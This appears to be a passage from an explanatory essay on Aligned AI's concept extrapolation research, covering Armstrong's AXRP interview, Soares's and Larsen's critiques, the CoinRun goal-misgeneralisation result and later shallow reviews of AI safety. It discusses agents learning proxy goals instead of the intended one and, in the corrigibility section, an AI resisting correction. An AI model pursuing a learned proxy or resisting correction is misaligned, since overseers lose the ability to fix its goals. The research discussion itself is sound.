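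Armstrong also discussed diamonds, on AXRP, but as a problem of definition. An AI whose goal is more diamonds has to extend the concept to unfamiliar futures. He suggested going back to the environments in which people first collected diamonds, where their preferences should be clear, and assuming that those preferences don't suddenly reverse later. Much of the frustration in his correspondence with Soares arose because Armstrong was explaining which goal the AI should have, while Soares was asking how to give it one.

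Soares wrote that asking for labels on ambiguous data belonged on a list of "shallow alignment ideas that are worth implementing". He said it would be embarrassing not to try it, and he was happy for people to test early versions. He thought requests for clarification would be a useful extra safeguard if someone could already make an AGI pursue a chosen concept.

In a footnote, Soares sorted the plans he had reviewed. In his view, about three approaches supported by MIRI tackled part of the hard problem, and one or two others might help with it. He put concept extrapolation in the next group, with the interpretability research of the time. He thought these approaches mostly did not address the core difficulty but might make AI slightly safer if other research solved it. He ranked most of the plans, at least nine, lower because he thought they assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it.

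Armstrong told AXRP that human feedback was a stopgap, which partly answers the charge of shallowness. But apart from the prudent average, Aligned AI does not seem to have published a replacement, so Soares's 2022 description still fits most of its work.

Filan approached the same difficulty by asking about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Armstrong said the question had just made him understand one of Soares's points, or at least a possible confusion. He saw corrigibility as another concept to extrapolate. People know what a well-intentioned human assistant is like, and they would need to extend that idea to a superhuman one. He contrasted this with the usual picture, in which people replace an AI's goals with better ones. An agent that extrapolates concepts would extend its values through its own process, and each change would look in retrospect like ordinary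 learning from evidence.

Such an agent might have less reason to resist correction, because it would treat a change as a discovery about the goal it already had. But developers would still have to build an agent that starts out this way. Soares had already answered a similar proposal in his post. He argued that deference to people may be a relatively simple concept, but that developers still wouldn't know how to make it an AGI's goal, or how to keep it as the goal after the left turn.

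### Getting a correct goal into a trained network

Thomas Larsen raised a more technical objection in 2022. He wrote most of the survey by Thomas and Eli, which covers about two dozen groups and researchers, and warned that many of his opinions in it were tentative. He liked Aligned AI's focus on distribution shift, the change from training conditions to those an AI meets later, because he considered it one of the fundamental hard parts of alignment. But even if concept extrapolation produced exactly the right reward function, he did not see how to make a deep learning system pursue it.

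His objection depends on how an AI uses its reward. Some agents plan explicitly. An agent of this kind has a model $m$ that predicts the outcome $m(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and it chooses the action whose predicted outcome scores highest:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\hat R\big(m(s,a)\big)$$

Larsen thought concept extrapolation might work well for agents that use the reward function $\hat R$ in every decision. If researchers replace a bad reward function with a better one, such an agent immediately starts to choose differently.

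In an agent trained end to end, the policy $\pi_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$, and the reward only affects how training changes those weights:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\hat R\big]$$

Each update takes a small step, of a size set by $\alpha$, in the direction that most increases the average reward. Once training ends, the agent acts without consulting $\hat R$. It has tendencies that earned reward in training, but it does not necessarily want what the reward measured. Larsen summarised this as "reward is not the optimization target". For example, the standard CoinRun agent trained on a correct reward but learned to run to the right.

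He also made much the same objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which one reader later compared with ACE. He put the chance that deep learning would lead to AGI at about 95%. On that view, a method that suited only explicit planners would probably not apply to the systems that mattered most.

The CoinRun result gives a partial answer that Larsen did not have in 2022. Aligned AI retrained its agent on the reward function that ACE had inferred, and the agent then got clearly more coins. So there is at least one way to get an extrapolated goal into a deep learning system, which is to use it as the reward in further training.

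The route worked because the extra training took place in levels with the coin in a random place. In ordinary levels, even a perfect reward function would have given training almost nothing to correct. So developers need both a better reward function and situations where the old and new goals call for different behaviour and the agent can practise safely. The CoinRun agent could run past coins and die repeatedly without harming anyone, but a car could not learn about pedestrians that way on real roads.

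The higher score also doesn't show what goal the network learned. Koch and colleagues had found that the two parts of their standard agent learned different proxies for the coin, although both were trained on the same correct reward. Nobody seems to have examined the ACE agent in that way. It may have learned to seek coins or to approach anything that looks roughly like one, and finding out which would require an environment where those two goals lead to different behaviour.

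If the extrapolation turned out to be wrong, developers could extrapolate and train again. That may be acceptable for a game or a content filter, but it would not be for an AI that could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed the mistake. Larsen's objection still holds in that case.

### Which changes in the world matter?

Filan's hardest questions on AXRP were about how an AI could tell an important change from a trivial one. The world keeps acquiring new features, and some, such as the growing length of the Bitcoin blockchain, have no bearing on what people value, while something that switched off everyone's consciousness would matter enormously. An AI might find neither kind of change in its training data, and Filan wondered whether this made reliable extrapolation impossible.

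Armstrong answered that human judgement separates the two cases very clearly, and that an AI would not need to examine every possibility. Adding atoms to a room vastly increases the number of ways to arrange them, but physicists cope by simplifying and using statistics.

Filan kept asking how a programmer would put that judgement into code. Armstrong's most specific suggestion was to score every candidate on several criteria at once and look for the lowest total, which he compared to minimising energy. Written out, this might be

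$$E(R)=w_1\,C(R)+w_2\,F(R)+w_3\,M(R)$$

where $C$ measures how complicated the candidate reward $R$ is and $F$ how often it reverses for no reason. $M$ measures how far it conflicts with people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what their own values should be like. Armstrong did not specify the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, or how to calculate the terms. The second term is especially difficult, because to recognise a reversal "for no reason" the AI must already know what counts as a good reason. If a person stops caring about a body that has permanently lost consciousness, the change has an obvious explanation. If the person stops caring because the blockchain has grown by one block, it doesn't. Filan's question was how an AI could know that, and the formula assumes that it does.

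Armstrong accepted that programmers would have to supply some of this knowledge, and thought they often did so without noticing. His example was a clickbait filter that treats list articles as suspicious. Clickbait attracts people's attention in a way that isn't good for them, so even this simple rule contains a judgement about what is good for people. He expected extrapolation rules to contain human values in the same way, and said researchers could test whether the rules worked.

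The example also shows how such rules can fail. A rule about lists is useful only while clickbait and lists occur together. If clickbait writers change their format, the filter has the problem that concept extrapolation was meant to solve. A rule that researchers build into the extrapolation process could fail in the same way, and the AI would then be relying on a faulty rule to repair its other concepts.

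### The shallow reviews

From 2023, a yearly series of "shallow reviews" listed the active research programmes in technical AI safety. Gavin gave concept extrapolation its own entry in the first review, naming Armstrong as a researcher and putting the full-time staff at four, with a question mark. He estimated that about 80 people worked on the most ambitious branch of interpretability and two on natural abstractions, one of the approaches that Soares preferred.

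Gavin summed up the programme's output for 2023 as a "good primer" and "solved a toy problem", which was much more restrained than the company's press release. The only critique he listed was Soares's from the year before. As the case for how the research might reduce the risk from AI, he quoted Bensinger's summary of the plan for an industry standard, which Bensinger had written to introduce his objections.

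Gavin listed the CoinRun paper separately, in an entry on recognising when an AI is outside its training conditions, among several papers by other researchers. He did not assess it. He also warned that his review as a whole probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) does not list concept extrapolation among the programmes with public output that year. The section on goal robustness, where Gavin had placed it, had shrunk to cover only mild optimisation, which aims for AIs that settle for good results instead of pursuing the best possible ones. The compilers moved programmes that had published nothing that year to a separate list, so the omission may reflect a quiet year more than a low opinion of the idea.

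By December 2025, when Arb Research published the third review, the series had grown from about 200 links to about 800. The review lists Aligned AI in a "see also" line, under an entry on overlooked ideas that might make AI both safer and more capable. The placement fits the company's hope of selling alignment to businesses as a way to make their algorithms work better.

The 2025 review covers goal misgeneralisation itself in an entry on the safety of reinforcement learning. The entry lists the minimax-regret method among the promising frameworks and names Abdel Sadek and Farrugia-Roberts, who worked on it. The reviewers still treated the problem as open more than two years after Aligned AI announced its CoinRun result. However, they spent only about two hours on each entry and cautioned that leaving out a paper or researcher was not strong evidence against its relevance.
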